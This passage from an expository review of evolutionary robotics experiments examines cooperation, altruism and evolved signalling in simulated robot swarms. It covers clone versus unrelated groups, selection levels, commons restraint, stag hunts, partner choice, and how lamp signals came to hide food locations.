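Two other differences between the conditions could have produced these results. One is that mixed populations try ten times as many genomes as clone populations, as in the lamp experiments. Waibel and colleagues removed this difference by giving clone groups one trial instead of ten and by cutting the mixed populations to 100 robots. Both kinds of population then tested 100 genomes, each in ten robot-trials. The mixed groups lost their lead on the solo task, which suggests that they had led because they tried more genomes. The clone groups stayed ahead on the other two tasks.

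The other difference concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each member contributed to a joint result. Every robot in the group got an equal share of the points from large tokens, so a robot that sat in a corner gained as much from them as the robots that pushed. This gave individual-level selection little basis for favoring robots that helped. In a further control, each large token was still worth ten points, but its two carriers got five each.

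With both differences removed, mixed groups under individual-level selection did better than mixed groups under group-level selection, but they still did worse than the clones on both tasks with large tokens. Altruism can't account for the remaining gap, since a large token now gave each carrier five times the benefit of a small one. Waibel and colleagues suggest that coordination is harder in a mixed group because each robot has to work with nine different partners that change every generation, while a clone works only with copies of itself. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it.

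One further experiment on the altruistic task showed most clearly how much it matters which robots receive the points. Mixed groups evolved under individual-level selection for 300 generations while large tokens gave points to the robots that carried them, and the groups came to collect a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. At generation 300, the experimenters went back to giving every group member one point for each large token. Robots that collected small tokens then outscored groupmates that helped with large ones, and by generation 500 the groups were collecting a larger proportion of the small tokens.

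Group performance fell over the same 200 generations, even though robots with higher scores were more likely to become parents in every generation. Selection acts on how a robot scores compared with its rivals, so average performance can decline while selection works as designed. The collapse was incomplete because some robots kept pushing large tokens by mistake rather than out of altruism. Their controllers were too simple to tell large tokens from small ones reliably.

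### Why selecting whole mixed groups works badly

Group-level selection should resolve this conflict, because a robot gains nothing by outscoring its own groupmates, and it did keep the mixed groups working on large tokens. But it selected good genomes so slowly that these groups came last on the solo task, and last on every task once the experimenters had equalised the number of genomes and corrected how credit was assigned.

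Suppose that every robot in a population of ten-robot groups scores one point, except for one robot with a better genome that scores two. Under individual-level selection, that robot has twice the usual chance of becoming a parent. Under group-level selection, the program first picks a group in proportion to its total score and then picks a random member. The better robot's group scores 11 and every other group scores 10, so the better robot's chance rises by only 10 per cent, and its nine ordinary groupmates get the same increase. In a clone group, all ten robots would carry the better genome and the group would score 20, so the genome's chance would double.

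Waibel and colleagues recommend clone groups as the safe choice when a designer can't tell in advance how much cooperation a task needs. They exclude tasks that reward specialisation, which they did not study. Their evidence comes from simulation, and in Waibel's thesis the balance between small and large items, the measure of altruism here, did not carry over to real robots.

### Restraint among robots that no one scores

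Researchers in France have studied robot cooperation with different methods. Nicolas Bredeche is an author of all the French studies described below, so together they count as one line of work independent of the Lausanne results.

Winfield objected that in evolutionary robotics the researcher chooses the parents. Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier developed a method that avoids this. Their 2011 paper *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* applies it to 100 simulated robots, each controlled by one active genome. As a robot moves about, it broadcasts slightly mutated copies of that genome to nearby robots, which store them. After 400 time steps, each robot replaces its active genome with one drawn at random from its store. There is no performance score. A genome persists only if the robots carrying it stay charged and meet other robots.

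Each robot burned one unit of energy per step and recharged from 800 food items, which held up to 50 units each. A controller output set how much of an item the robot took. The item then disappeared and grew back after a delay proportional to the amount taken. If a robot ran out of energy, it stopped and lost its genome. The setup was a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more from a shared resource until the resource fails and everyone suffers. Montanier and Bredeche measured altruism as the energy that a robot had room to store but left behind.

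The researchers tried 16 values for the longest delay before food grew back, from 25 to 400 steps, and ran each 600 times. When food grew back quickly, robots took nearly everything they could. Once the longest delay reached about 100 steps, they left some food. Genomes travelled only short distances and changed little on the way, so a robot's neighbours probably often carried genomes much like its own, even though nobody had arranged the robots by kinship.

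As the delay rose further, restraint stayed about the same and the number of active robots fell. At the longest delay, the arena could supply at most 800 × 50/400 = 100 units per step, exactly what 100 robots burn. All 100 could survive only if they harvested every item the moment it reappeared.

It is less clear how far the restraint helped other robots. Because the delay is proportional to the amount taken, the average number of missing items depends only on how much energy the robots harvest in total. A robot that takes small portions from many items causes as many missing items, on average, as one that takes the same total in large portions from a few. It leaves more items for others only if it harvests less in total, which the measure does not track.

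Two of the 2011 results add to the doubt. In one, robots that had evolved with a delay of 400 steps moved to an easier arena with a delay of 200. Restraint dropped at once and the number of active robots rose, but both changes reversed over the following generations. Montanier and Bredeche could not fully explain why the better survivors failed to last. In the other, they favoured kin directly by making each robot prefer the stored genome closest to its previous one. This roughly doubled restraint but left fewer robots active.

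A later experiment provides better evidence that restraint can help a population. In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* (2013), Montanier and Bredeche gave robots 400,000 steps in an easy arena, then lengthened the delay by 80 steps every 4,000 steps until every population died out. They did 500 runs with each of three kinds of robot. The first always left 5 of an item's 50 units, the second always left 40, and the third could evolve how much it left.

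The populations that left 5 units survived best at first, but from about step 600,000 to step 700,000, more of the populations that left 40 were still alive. By then a fully harvested item took more than 4,000 steps to return, ten times a genome's working life, and the arena could sustain about ten robots. The robots that could evolve how much they left behind left almost nothing while food was plentiful and about 5 units once it became scarce. They did not evolve to leave the amount that worked best in the harshest conditions, but they rarely did worse than both the 5-unit and 40-unit populations.

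In their 2013 experiment, Montanier and Bredeche also measured how far the robots roamed. Theory predicts that altruists should stay close to home, where their neighbours are likely to be relatives. But in the harsh arena, the robots that left 40 units roamed further than those that left 5. When Montanier and Bredeche replayed the evolved genomes under identical conditions in an easy arena, the robots that had evolved under the more generous rule roamed less, an effect that hunger and scattered food had hidden during evolution.

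### When helping pays but takes two

Cooperation can fail to evolve even when it requires no sacrifice in the end. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, studied the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. A hunter can catch a hare alone for a small reward or join a partner to catch a stag for a much larger one, but a hunter that goes after a stag alone gets nothing. Cooperation benefits both hunters, but it is hard to start.

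Two simulated robots shared an arena with hares and stags, which did not move. A robot caught its prey by staying close to it for 800 of the trial's 20,000 steps. Catching a hare earned 50 points, and catching a stag earned each robot 500 if both were there at the moment of capture. Selection acted on each robot's own score, averaged over five random partners, in populations of 20 that evolved for 3,000 generations. The robots had first evolved in an arena with only hares, so they were already competent solitary hunters.

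In theory, a population needs only a few stag hunters to switch from hares to stags. A stag hunter that is paired with another stag hunter a tenth of the time averages 50 points per hunt, the same as a hare hunter. In a population of 20, three stag hunters are enough, because each has 2 chances in 19 of drawing another. When Bernard and colleagues simulated the game with a single gene that decided between hares and stags, all 30 populations switched to stags. But when the robots had to do the hunting, stag hunting appeared in only one population out of 30, and even there stags made up less than 30 per cent of the prey.

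In the single-gene model, one mutation turns a hare hunter into a competent stag hunter, but a robot needs several because it has to prefer a different prey and also reach the same animal as its partner. The few populations that managed this all evolved the same strategy, in which the two robots circled each other, keeping each other in view as they approached a stag.

Pairing each robot with its own clone helped only a little. A mutant's partner then always has the same mutation, so a population no longer needs several stag hunters to appear at once. But only four of the 30 populations switched to stags, and two more mostly switched. Awarding 50 points for a stag caught alone removed the risk of hunting stags, but 25 of the 30 populations still hunted mainly alone. In both cases the obstacle was a lack of coordination skill, which relatedness and safer payoffs do not provide.

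In Lausanne, by contrast, clone groups evolved to move large tokens within 300 generations. Those robots started from random controllers, so they had no solitary habits to give up. Ten of them also shared a small arena, so two robots must often have reached the same token by accident. Bernard and colleagues found evidence that such chance meetings help cooperation evolve. When they reduced the number of prey from 18 to 6, the two hunters met at the same animal more often, and stags made up over 30 per cent of the catch in nine populations. With 30 prey, cooperation did not evolve.

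### Robots that choose their partners

Unrelated individuals might also cooperate because each can leave a selfish partner for a better one. The 2020 paper *Learning to Cooperate in a Socially Optimal Way in Swarm Robotics*, by Paul Ecoffet, Jean-Baptiste André and Bredeche, applied this idea to a swarm in which each robot optimised its own gain. Partner choice led to cooperation when the swarm was large and interactions were long. A robot in a small swarm has few other partners to choose from, and if interactions are short, it loses little from a bad one.

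The same three researchers looked for the limits of the mechanism with simpler simulated agents that had no bodies. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, let 100 agents move among patches of food, where each agent decided how much effort x to invest. Its payoff on a patch with the ideal number of agents was

5x + 5y − x²/2

where y is the average investment of the others there. Whatever the others do, an agent does best in the short run by investing 5. If everyone does so, each gets 37.5 points. If everyone invests 10, each gets 50, but an agent that invests 5 among partners that invest 10 gets 62.5. The agents chose patches partly by how much the agents already there had invested, and selection acted on each agent's total payoff. They could not punish a selfish partner by investing less, so their only response was to go elsewhere.

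Investments above 5 evolved only in a narrow range of conditions. When the ideal group was two agents per patch, cooperation needed at least 50 patches for the 100 agents. With fewer patches, each one was already overcrowded, so agents had no reason to attract others by being generous. Cooperation never evolved when the ideal group had three or more members, because one agent's effort then barely changed the average that others saw. Nor did it evolve when group size did not affect the payoff. A higher penalty for moving also reduced cooperation. Where generosity did evolve, better partners repaid it within the agent's lifetime, so it was not altruism in the Lausanne group's sense.

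Ecoffet and colleagues use the result to explain why biologists have found no evidence of partner choice in group hunts by lions or chimpanzees. They suggest that where prey is rare, other animals will join a hunt because they have no better option. The explanation is plausible, but their model shows only that scarcity could have this effect.

A companion study, *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021), tested how well different training methods learn to choose a partner. It used the same payoff but let only one agent learn. That agent met a series of partners with fixed strategies and could accept one per episode, for at most 50 points. The study compared an evolution strategy, which tries variants of the whole controller and moves towards those with the best total scores, with PPO, a gradient method that adjusts the controller's weights according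 to the rewards that followed its individual actions.

When every partner was willing to cooperate, both methods came close to the maximum. When only one in ten was willing, the evolution strategy still averaged 46.2 points, while PPO averaged 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. These episodes were ten times longer, so the agent could expect to meet as many willing partners as before. The added encounters did not affect the evolution strategy, which used only an episode's total score, but PPO learned from individual steps, most of which were now uninformative. Ecoffet and colleagues had tuned PPO extensively and left the evolution strategy at its default settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the evolution strategy's controllers had at most 34 parameters, and the partners never adapted.

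*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies software agents that learn to select partners in social dilemmas without prior information. These agents can leave a bad partner, but they don't have to reach the same stag at the same time, which most of the robot hunters failed to do.

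## Signalling food under four kinds of selection

Communication is harder to evolve than pushing tokens, because information helps the group only if other robots respond to it, while pushing a token helps whatever they do next. According to the 2020 review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a signal and the response to it have to evolve together, because either one alone is useless or harmful and selection can easily remove it.

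Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred robots with lamps under four kinds of selection. Under three, the robots evolved to use their lamps in ways that brought the group more food. Under the fourth, they got less food than robots without working lamps.

The robots faced the task in which food and poison are both red and look alike from a distance. A robot at the food can save the others a trip to the poison by lighting its blue lamp. Using the lamp carries no direct penalty, but Floreano and colleagues count lighting it at the food as a disadvantage to the signaller, because it draws competitors to a ring with room for only eight robots and can reduce the signaller's own feeding time.

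### Four treatments, each with its own control

The experiment crossed two kinds of group (ten clones or ten unrelated robots) with individual-level and group-level selection. Under group-level selection, the 200 parents were all the robots in the best 20 groups. The experimenters ran each of the four treatments 20 times for 500 generations, and another 20 times with the lamps disabled, for a total of 160 separately evolved populations.

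The treatments differ in more than relatedness, for example in the number of genomes tested. Comparing each treatment with its own lampless control isolates the effect of the lamps from these other differences.

The article describes a controller with ten inputs, 30 weights and 240 bits. Mitri's thesis reports the same results but adds a constant bias input to the controller. The extra input probably makes little difference, since the red objects are visible across the whole arena and a robot's camera almost always detects something.

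Floreano and colleagues described the evolved behaviour of each population with two scores between −1 and 1. The signalling score is the fraction of a robot's time at the food that its lamp is on, minus the same fraction for the poison. A robot whose lamp is always on at the food and always off at the poison scores 1, and one that does the opposite scores −1. For the response score, they placed a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its lamp on and checked after half a second whether the first robot had moved closer or further away. They tested each of a group's ten robots four times, subtracted the number of retreats from the number of approaches and divided by 40.

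The signalling score measures flashing only at the food and the poison, whose two paper circles cover about 4 per cent of the arena floor. A robot that flashed everywhere else would score 0, the same as a robot that never used its lamp.

### Foraging with the lamps disabled

Robots without lamps evolved in every treatment to reach the food quickly and stay there, and more than half of them found it within the first 30 seconds. Clones under group-level selection did best. The two treatments with individual-level selection came next and did not differ significantly from each other. Unrelated robots under group-level selection came last, as they did in the token-pushing task for solitary robots.

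Unexpectedly, clones did better here under group-level selection, although the level of selection had made no difference to them in the token experiments. This may be due to luck, since clones differ only in accidents such as where they start. Ranking whole groups averages out the luck of ten robots, whereas ranking robots one by one lets a lucky robot with a mediocre genome become a parent. This explanation is only a guess, because Waibel and colleagues saw no such effect when they bred from the best 30 per cent of their token pushers.

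The table below uses rounded scores for the lampless robots from Zimmer's contemporary account, *Evolving Robotspeak* (2007). Floreano and colleagues describe performance as a sum over ten trials of 1,200 steps, which could reach 12,000, but their published scores fit a maximum of 600. Mitri gives 0.43 and 0.33 for the same populations that score 259.6 and 197.0 in their article. On a scale of 600, ten points correspond to one second on the food in a one-minute trial, minus any time on the poison.

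| Groups | Selection | Score without lamps | Effect of lamps on score | Where robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Group-level | about 200 | +14.1% | At the food in 12 replicates, at the poison in 8 |
| Clones | Individual-level | about 170 | Gain | At the food, or weakly at the poison |
| Unrelated | Group-level | about 120 | Gain | At the food, or weakly at the poison |
| Unrelated | Individual-level | about 160 | −4.7% | Away from the food in all 20 |

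The gains in the two middle rows were 7.1 and 16.7 per cent. All four effects were statistically significant.

### Lighting up at the food or at the poison

Clones under group-level selection evolved two conventions. In 12 replicates, the robots lit their lamps mainly at the food, and in all 12 they also approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit them mainly at the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Across the 20 replicates, the more a population signalled at the food rather than the poison, the more its robots approached blue light (a rank correlation of 0.74).

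Clones have an advantage here because one genome determines how all the robots in a group use their lamps and respond to lamps. If a random genome happens to combine lighting up at the food with driving towards blue, all ten robots do both in the first trial. In a group of unrelated robots, a robot with that genome would be the only one to respond in that way and the only one whose lamp was worth following.

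The split of 12 to 8 could easily arise by chance, so it is no evidence that either convention is more likely to evolve. But populations that lit up at the food and approached blue scored higher, averaging 259.6 (standard deviation 29.5), against 197.0 (16.8) for populations that lit up at the poison and avoided blue. These scores correspond to about 26 and 20 seconds of feeding per minute.

In principle, a warning is as informative as an invitation, because there are only two red objects and ruling one out identifies the other. Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons why warnings work less well in practice. A robot at the food stays there and can keep its lamp on while it feeds, whereas a robot that detects poison does best to leave. Robots feeding around the food also block its red light, so their blue lamps make the food easier to see from a distance. A further drawback is that a robot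 has to drive onto the poison and lose points before it can warn others.

Robots that signalled poison may have done no better than robots with disabled lamps. Floreano and colleagues do not compare each convention separately with these controls, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In this treatment, the 12 replicates that signalled food scored 259.6 and the eight that signalled poison scored 197.0, which gives an overall average of about 235. If that is 14.1 per cent above the controls, the controls scored about 206. On this estimate, signalling food raised performance by about a quarter, while signalling poison did not raise it.

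### Why the worse convention persisted

Selection acted for hundreds of generations on populations that signalled at the poison, and a better convention existed. Still, under group-level selection on clones, no population changed from one established convention to the other in the last 200 generations. The combinations of signal and response show why:

| | Robots approach blue | Robots avoid blue |
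|---|---|---|
| Lamps on at the food | They gather at the food | They stay away from the food |
| Lamps on at the poison | They gather at the poison | They stay away from the poison |

A population in the bottom right corner can reach the top left only by changing both its signal and its response. If it changes one first, its robots drive to the poison or avoid the food. In a clone group all ten robots carry the change, so the whole group does badly and its members do not become parents. Floreano and colleagues describe each convention as a peak separated from the other by a valley of lower performance, an image from the geneticist Sewall Wright.

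Mutations that switch both a robot's signalling and its response to blue light at once are too unlikely to matter. Whether a robot lights up at the food or the poison depends mainly on two weights, and how it steers in response to blue light depends on eight more. If a complete switch needed only four particular bits to flip, each with a probability of 0.01, the chance of all four flipping in one new genome would be one in 100 million. The eight populations that signalled at the poison produced 160,000 new genomes in total in the last 200 generations.

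Robots that signalled poison in this treatment had their lamps on 82.3 per cent of the time when they detected it, which suggests that selection was maintaining the habit even if warnings brought no more food than disabled lamps. The rest of the controller had probably adapted to the warnings. When blue light reliably marks the poison, a robot can drive straight at any red object without a blue light, but it would do worse than a lampless robot if the warnings stopped. This may be why populations did not cross the valley by first ceasing to signal.

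The fitness valley between the two conventions was shallower in the two other treatments where lamps helped. Those populations evolved the same two conventions, with matching responses, and the ones that signalled food again did better. But robots that signalled poison had their lamps on for only 18.3 per cent of the time they detected it (clones under individual-level selection) or 24.0 per cent (unrelated robots under group-level selection). Such a weak signal gives the others little information, so a mutation that weakens or reverses the response to blue does its carriers little harm. In the last 200 generations, three populations of clones under individual-level selection and one of unrelated robots under group-level selection switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

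A worse system of communication was therefore easier to replace when it barely worked. Floreano and colleagues compare the conventions that persisted to the dialects of the dance honeybees use to direct one another to flowers. In both cases, accidents of evolutionary history determined which of several workable systems a population ended up with. The researchers do not explain why the warnings were so much weaker in these two treatments. A possible reason is that both treatments were also less effective than group-level selection on clones at improving plain foraging, as the controls without lamps showed.

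### Unrelated robots under individual-level selection

Unrelated robots under individual-level selection, by contrast, tended to light up when they were far from the food in all 20 replicates. In 17 of the 20, the robots tended to approach blue light, even though it would have made sense to ignore or avoid it. A split that uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in 300 if attraction and avoidance were equally likely. As a group, these robots did worse than unrelated robots with disabled lamps.

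Floreano and colleagues explain the attraction by the fact that, early on, the robots still flashed at random but were already gathering at the food, so their light was a cue to it. If six of the ten robots are at the food, the other four are scattered around the arena, and every lamp is on half the time, then on average three lamps shine at the food and two in various other places. Selection therefore favours attraction to blue even though no robot has evolved to signal.

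Once robots follow blue light, a robot that lights up at the food attracts competitors. Robots that stay dark there and light up elsewhere keep more room at the food, so their genomes spread. By then, attraction to blue is widespread, and it takes many generations to disappear.

To check the first step, the researchers ran further populations of robots whose lamps could only flash at random, and these robots did evolve to approach blue. The 2007 article mentions this experiment without showing the data. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) later published the data, along with a generation-by-generation account of how the light lost most of its information about the food. The 2007 article also reports that attraction to blue declined significantly over the last 200 generations, as expected if following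 the light no longer helped. But some attraction remained after 500 generations, which fits the explanation less well, because that is a long time for a harmful habit to last in a population that had evolved to forage within a few dozen. Either following the light did little harm or it still helped a little.

The explanation also leaves unclear why clones evolved to avoid blue in seven replicates under group-level selection, since their random lamps must have clustered at the food too. Perhaps it mattered that clones in a group share the same signal and response. A genome that made robots light up at the poison and avoid blue would work as soon as it appeared, even in an early generation when too few robots reached the food for random lamps to be a useful guide. Floreano and colleagues do not discuss this.

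### How each robot gains and all of them lose

Among the token pushers, average performance fell even though selection favoured the higher scorers. The same can happen with lamps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot gets an extra 0.6 seconds of feeding per trial by lighting up away from the food, because fewer others crowd it, and that each of its nine groupmates loses 0.15 seconds by following the light.

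A robot that lights its lamp in the open scores 0.6 seconds more than one that does not, however its groupmates behave. Its genome spreads until every robot in the population does the same. Each robot then gains 0.6 seconds from its own lamp and loses 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 seconds to the lamps of the others, leaving it 0.75 seconds worse off than before. A robot that turned its lamp off again in the open would lose a further 0.6 seconds.

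With the same numbers, selection acts against misleading lights in the other treatments. In a clone group, all ten robots carry the mutation, so each loses 0.75 seconds and the group falls behind clone groups without it. Among unrelated robots under group-level selection, a mutant's own gain counts toward its group's total, but so do the 1.35 seconds that its groupmates together lose, so its group is less likely to be among the best 20.

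In this example the robot benefits from its own extra feeding time, and the harm to the others is a side effect. Harming groupmates would by itself bring little benefit. Each robot competes with 999 others to become a parent, and only nine of them share its arena, so lowering those nine robots' scores could raise its rank by at most nine places.

The advantage of keeping others away from the food was probably small. Robots without lamps in this treatment fed for about 16 seconds a minute, so on average about three of the ten were at the food at any moment. The ring of eight around the food can have filled only towards the end of a trial. But a small disadvantage is enough to eliminate helping among unrelated robots. In the test of Hamilton's rule, they stopped sharing food even when they lost only a hundredth of what the others gained.

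The collective loss was also small. A drop of 4.7 per cent from 16 seconds is about three quarters of a second of feeding per minute, and the invented numbers were chosen to match this. Zimmer wrote that the robots ended up "performing disastrously", which overstates the loss. The direction of the effect is well supported, though. In a later experiment with groups of eight, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) also found that unrelated robots that could see blue light did worse than unrelated robots that were blind to it.

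The 2007 article does not report the more dramatic behaviour described in some popular accounts. Abrams, in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, an item in Discover magazine, described "cheater" robots that lit up to pass the poison off as food while they fed in the dark, and heroic ones that signalled danger and died to save the others. In the article, unrelated robots lit up away from the food, but the open floor is far larger than the patch of poison, so most of their light may not have marked any particular place. No robot died of the poison. A robot only lost points while it stayed on the poison, and it lost the same number whether or not its lamp was lit, so it lost nothing by signalling there.

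Floreano and colleagues call the lights a "deceptive signaling strategy", but two years later Floreano and Keller described the same treatment as one in which communication had not emerged. Whether or not "deception" is the right word, the lights reduced the robots' food.

### One treatment in four

Misleading lights evolved in only one of the four treatments, the one with unrelated groupmates and individual-level selection. They evolved in all 20 replicates of that treatment, a result that would occur less than once in forty experiments if the true chance per replicate were below about 83 per cent. Changing either condition was enough to produce signals that helped the group on average.

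The experimenters chose the four treatments as the extremes of two scales, so the proportion of one in four can't be used to estimate how common deception is among animals or machines. They could as easily have tested more combinations close to one of the four. Most animal groups fall somewhere between clones and unrelated individuals, a range that Mitri and colleagues explored later.

Floreano and colleagues note that most elaborate systems of communication in nature occur in groups of relatives, which agrees with their results. Examples include the chemical trails of ants and quorum sensing in bacteria, in which cells of the same clone release a substance and change their behaviour once enough of it builds up. Floreano and colleagues name humans as the main exception and suggest that people can inform strangers without losing out because favours are returned and reputations matter. The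 robots could not recognise one another or remember past encounters, so neither reciprocity nor reputation could make honest signalling beneficial among unrelated robots.

*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* proposes a general rule that a swarm does better at its designer's task the more closely each individual's interest aligns with the welfare of the group. The lamp experiment supports this only in part, because alignment predicts whether the lamps helped or harmed but not which robots found the most food. Unrelated robots under group-level selection had aligned interests and signalled cooperatively, but they scored about 120 without lamps and gained at most 16.7 per cent with them, reaching no more than about 140. Unrelated robots under individual-level selection misled one another and still scored about 152. Individual-level selection was so much better at finding good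 foragers among unrelated robots that this outweighed the damage done by the lamps.

A designer can avoid this trade-off by using clones under group-level selection, which had both the best foraging and helpful signals. Floreano and Keller chose that combination for a swarm of small aircraft that had to find rescue workers on the ground by their radio signals and link them in a network. The score was the amount of data that the rescuers could exchange in 30 minutes, which did not show how much any one aircraft had contributed. An aircraft that kept searching could also weaken a link that others had set up. In simulation, the evolved teams quickly found a rescuer at an unknown position and kept up a reliable voice connection with another.

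## How robots came to hide the location of food

In their 2009 article, Mitri and colleagues tracked the robots' use of light through all 500 generations to find out how unrelated robots under individual-level selection came to light up away from the food. They kept the same arena, robots and selection as before and ran 20 replicates of each experiment.

### Light as a by-product of feeding

A signal and the response to it are useless without each other, so how communication starts is a puzzle. The usual answer, Mitri explains, is that signals start out as cues. For example, a predator that notices a bird is injured will attack it. Once predators reliably do this, birds can evolve to fake an injury to draw predators away from their young.

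To test whether the lamps could have started as a cue, Mitri and colleagues disconnected them from the controller and made each one flash at random, with a probability of one half at every time step. The robots could no longer evolve to signal, but those that had evolved to find the food stayed there with their lamps still flashing. In every generation after the second, blue light was more intense at the food than in the rest of the arena. The food is so small that a few robots feeding there are enough to produce this effect. If three robots in ten are feeding, three tenths of the light comes from about a fiftieth of the floor.

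After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light. Their average response score from generation 9 to generation 500 was 0.2, which means 20 more approaches than retreats per hundred tests.

### Measuring how much the light gives away

How bright the food looks is only a rough guide to how useful the light is, because a robot has to decide which way to drive from wherever it is. Mitri and colleagues therefore used what the robots saw to build an index of information based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

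The camera's view has four quadrants. At each time step until a robot reaches the food, the analysis ranks the quadrants from the most blue light to the least and notes the rank of the quadrant where the food lies. Over many steps this gives four proportions: p₁ is how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, p₂ how often it lay in the second brightest, and so on. The uncertainty that remains about the food's direction is

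H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

If the light is useless, each proportion is one quarter and H has its largest value, ln 4, or about 1.39. If the food always lies in the brightest quadrant, H is 0. The index rescales this to run from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect information:

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

Suppose the food is in the brightest quadrant 52 per cent of the time and in each of the other three 16 per cent. The brightest quadrant contributes 0.52 × 0.654 = 0.340 to H and each of the other three contributes 0.16 × 1.833 = 0.293, so H is about 1.22. The index is then (1.386 − 1.220)/1.386, or about 0.12.

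With an index of 0.12, a robot in this example that always headed for the brightest quadrant would be right about twice as often as one that guessed. In a later experiment by Mitri, groups of eight clones, which had every reason to help one another, reached only 0.16. Scores are low partly because the index also counts the steps in which a robot sees no blue light.

Swapping the four proportions around does not change H, so lights that consistently pointed away from the food would still score as informative. If the food lay in the *dimmest* quadrant 52 per cent of the time, the index would still be 0.12, because a robot could find the food by driving away from blue. When the index falls towards zero, the light has become a poor guide to the food, whether a robot approaches it or avoids it.

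### The lamps go dark at the food

In the second experiment, the controller operated the lamps, so the use of the lamps could evolve. For the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time wherever they were. As they got better at finding food, their light revealed its location, just as in the experiment with random flashing, and the index rose to 0.12 at generation 16.

After that, the robots lit their lamps less often near the food, because a robot whose lamp was off there was more likely to keep its place, and so slightly more likely to reproduce.

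Over the generations, the robots used their lamps less, and the drop was largest at the food. The information their light gave about the food's location declined steeply from generation 16 to generation 46. After generation 52, the robots lit up less at the food than at the poison in every generation, and less than on the open floor in all but one.

The robots' attraction to blue light kept rising until about generation 36, twenty generations after the information in the light had peaked. This was probably because following the light was still better than guessing, even as it became less reliable. The attraction then declined until about generation 200.

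| | Lamps flash at random | Controller operates lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Information about food | Rises quickly, and is higher than in the other experiment after generation 22 | Peaks at 0.12 in generation 16, then falls steeply until generation 46 |
| Average response to blue | 0.2 (generations 9–500) | 0.06 (generations 36–500) |
| Time with lamp lit at the food | 50% | 13% (last ten generations) |

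The light started as a cue and became a signal, since both the robots' use of their lamps and their response to the light had evolved. It was an odd signal, though, because selection had shaped it to carry less information than the original cue.

Mitri and colleagues expect that animals, too, will evolve to hide cues that help rivals or enemies, although some cues are hard to remove. Small rodents can't cross a forest floor at night without making noise that an owl might hear, but they can evolve to move differently or avoid the noisiest ground. Hiding was easier for the robots, whose cameras detected only red and blue light. A robot with its lamp off was nearly invisible to the others.

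### Why some light remained

A robot loses nothing by switching off its lamp, so a simple calculation of each robot's best strategy would predict that lamps at the food are always off. But after 500 generations, the lamps there were still on about an eighth of the time, and the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between the robots that emit light and the robots that follow it. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others respond. As fewer robots light up there, blue light becomes a poorer guide to food, and selection for following it weakens. Once fewer robots follow it, a robot that lights up at the food loses little, so selection no longer removes the genomes that make it do so, and mutation keeps producing new ones.

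A rough calculation shows how much the followers' response could matter. Let L be the fraction of time that lamps are lit at the food, and A the average response to blue. Random weights light a lamp half the time, so suppose that mutation moves L towards one half by 0.01 × (0.5 − L) per generation, and that selection lowers it by 0.5 × A × L(1 − L). L then settles where the two effects cancel:

0.01 × (0.5 − L) = 0.5 × A × L(1 − L)

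The constants 0.01 and 0.5 are invented to match the end state of the experiment. With A = 0.06, the lamps settle at 14 per cent. If the robots had stayed as attracted to blue as they were when the lamps flashed at random (A = 0.2), the lamps would have settled at 5 per cent. So in this sketch, the weaker attraction nearly triples the amount of light left over.

The evidence for the feedback is limited. For each generation, Mitri and colleagues estimated how strongly selection favoured staying dark at the food, using the correlation across the 1,000 robots between lighting up there and performance. This pressure tended to be higher in generations when the robots were more attracted to blue, but the average correlation was only 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between replicates, and it was significant in just 11 of the 20 replicates.

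With 500 generations, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to reach statistical significance. Each generation also descends from the one before, so the data points are not independent and the test is too lenient. On the other hand, luck affects the robots' scores, so the estimate of selection pressure in any one generation is noisy, which makes real correlations harder to detect. The result is compatible with the feedback but does not establish it. A more direct test would hold the followers' response fixed at several levels and measure how dark the food became at each.

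### The test with fewer mutations

If mutation causes the remaining light, then reducing mutation should reduce the light. Mitri and colleagues tested this by cutting both mutation and crossover a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. They could not do this from the start, because populations with so few mutations lacked the variation to evolve good foraging. The article gives the normal mutation rate as 0.1 per bit in one passage and 0.01 in another. Mitri's thesis gives it as 0.01, cut to 0.0001, so only about one new genome in 38 carried any mutation.

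The lamps were then lit at the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, but neither the information index nor the attraction to blue changed significantly. Mitri and colleagues explain that the robots also foraged better with fewer harmful mutations, so more of them gathered at the food, and the larger crowd made up for each robot lighting its lamp less often. Their measure of concentration at the food rose from 0.83 to 0.91. That increase of about a tenth is smaller than the one-third drop in lighting it has to offset. With 20 replicates, the experiment may also have missed a real difference.

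The drop in light was surprisingly small. With a hundredth of the mutation, the rough calculation above gives lamps lit about 0.2 per cent of the time, and 250 generations should have been long enough to reach that level. Either selection against light at the food was far weaker than the calculation assumes, which would support the feedback explanation, or the average of 8 per cent is misleading. The standard deviation was 0.24, close to the largest possible for an average that low. If this is the spread between replicates, as the article's methods imply, then most populations must have been almost dark while one or two were lit most of the time. For example, two replicates at 80 per cent and eighteen at zero would give exactly these figures.

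### Two hundred thousand robots

Mitri and colleagues pooled all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 replicates. Of these, 61.5 per cent never lit up at the food, and 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time.

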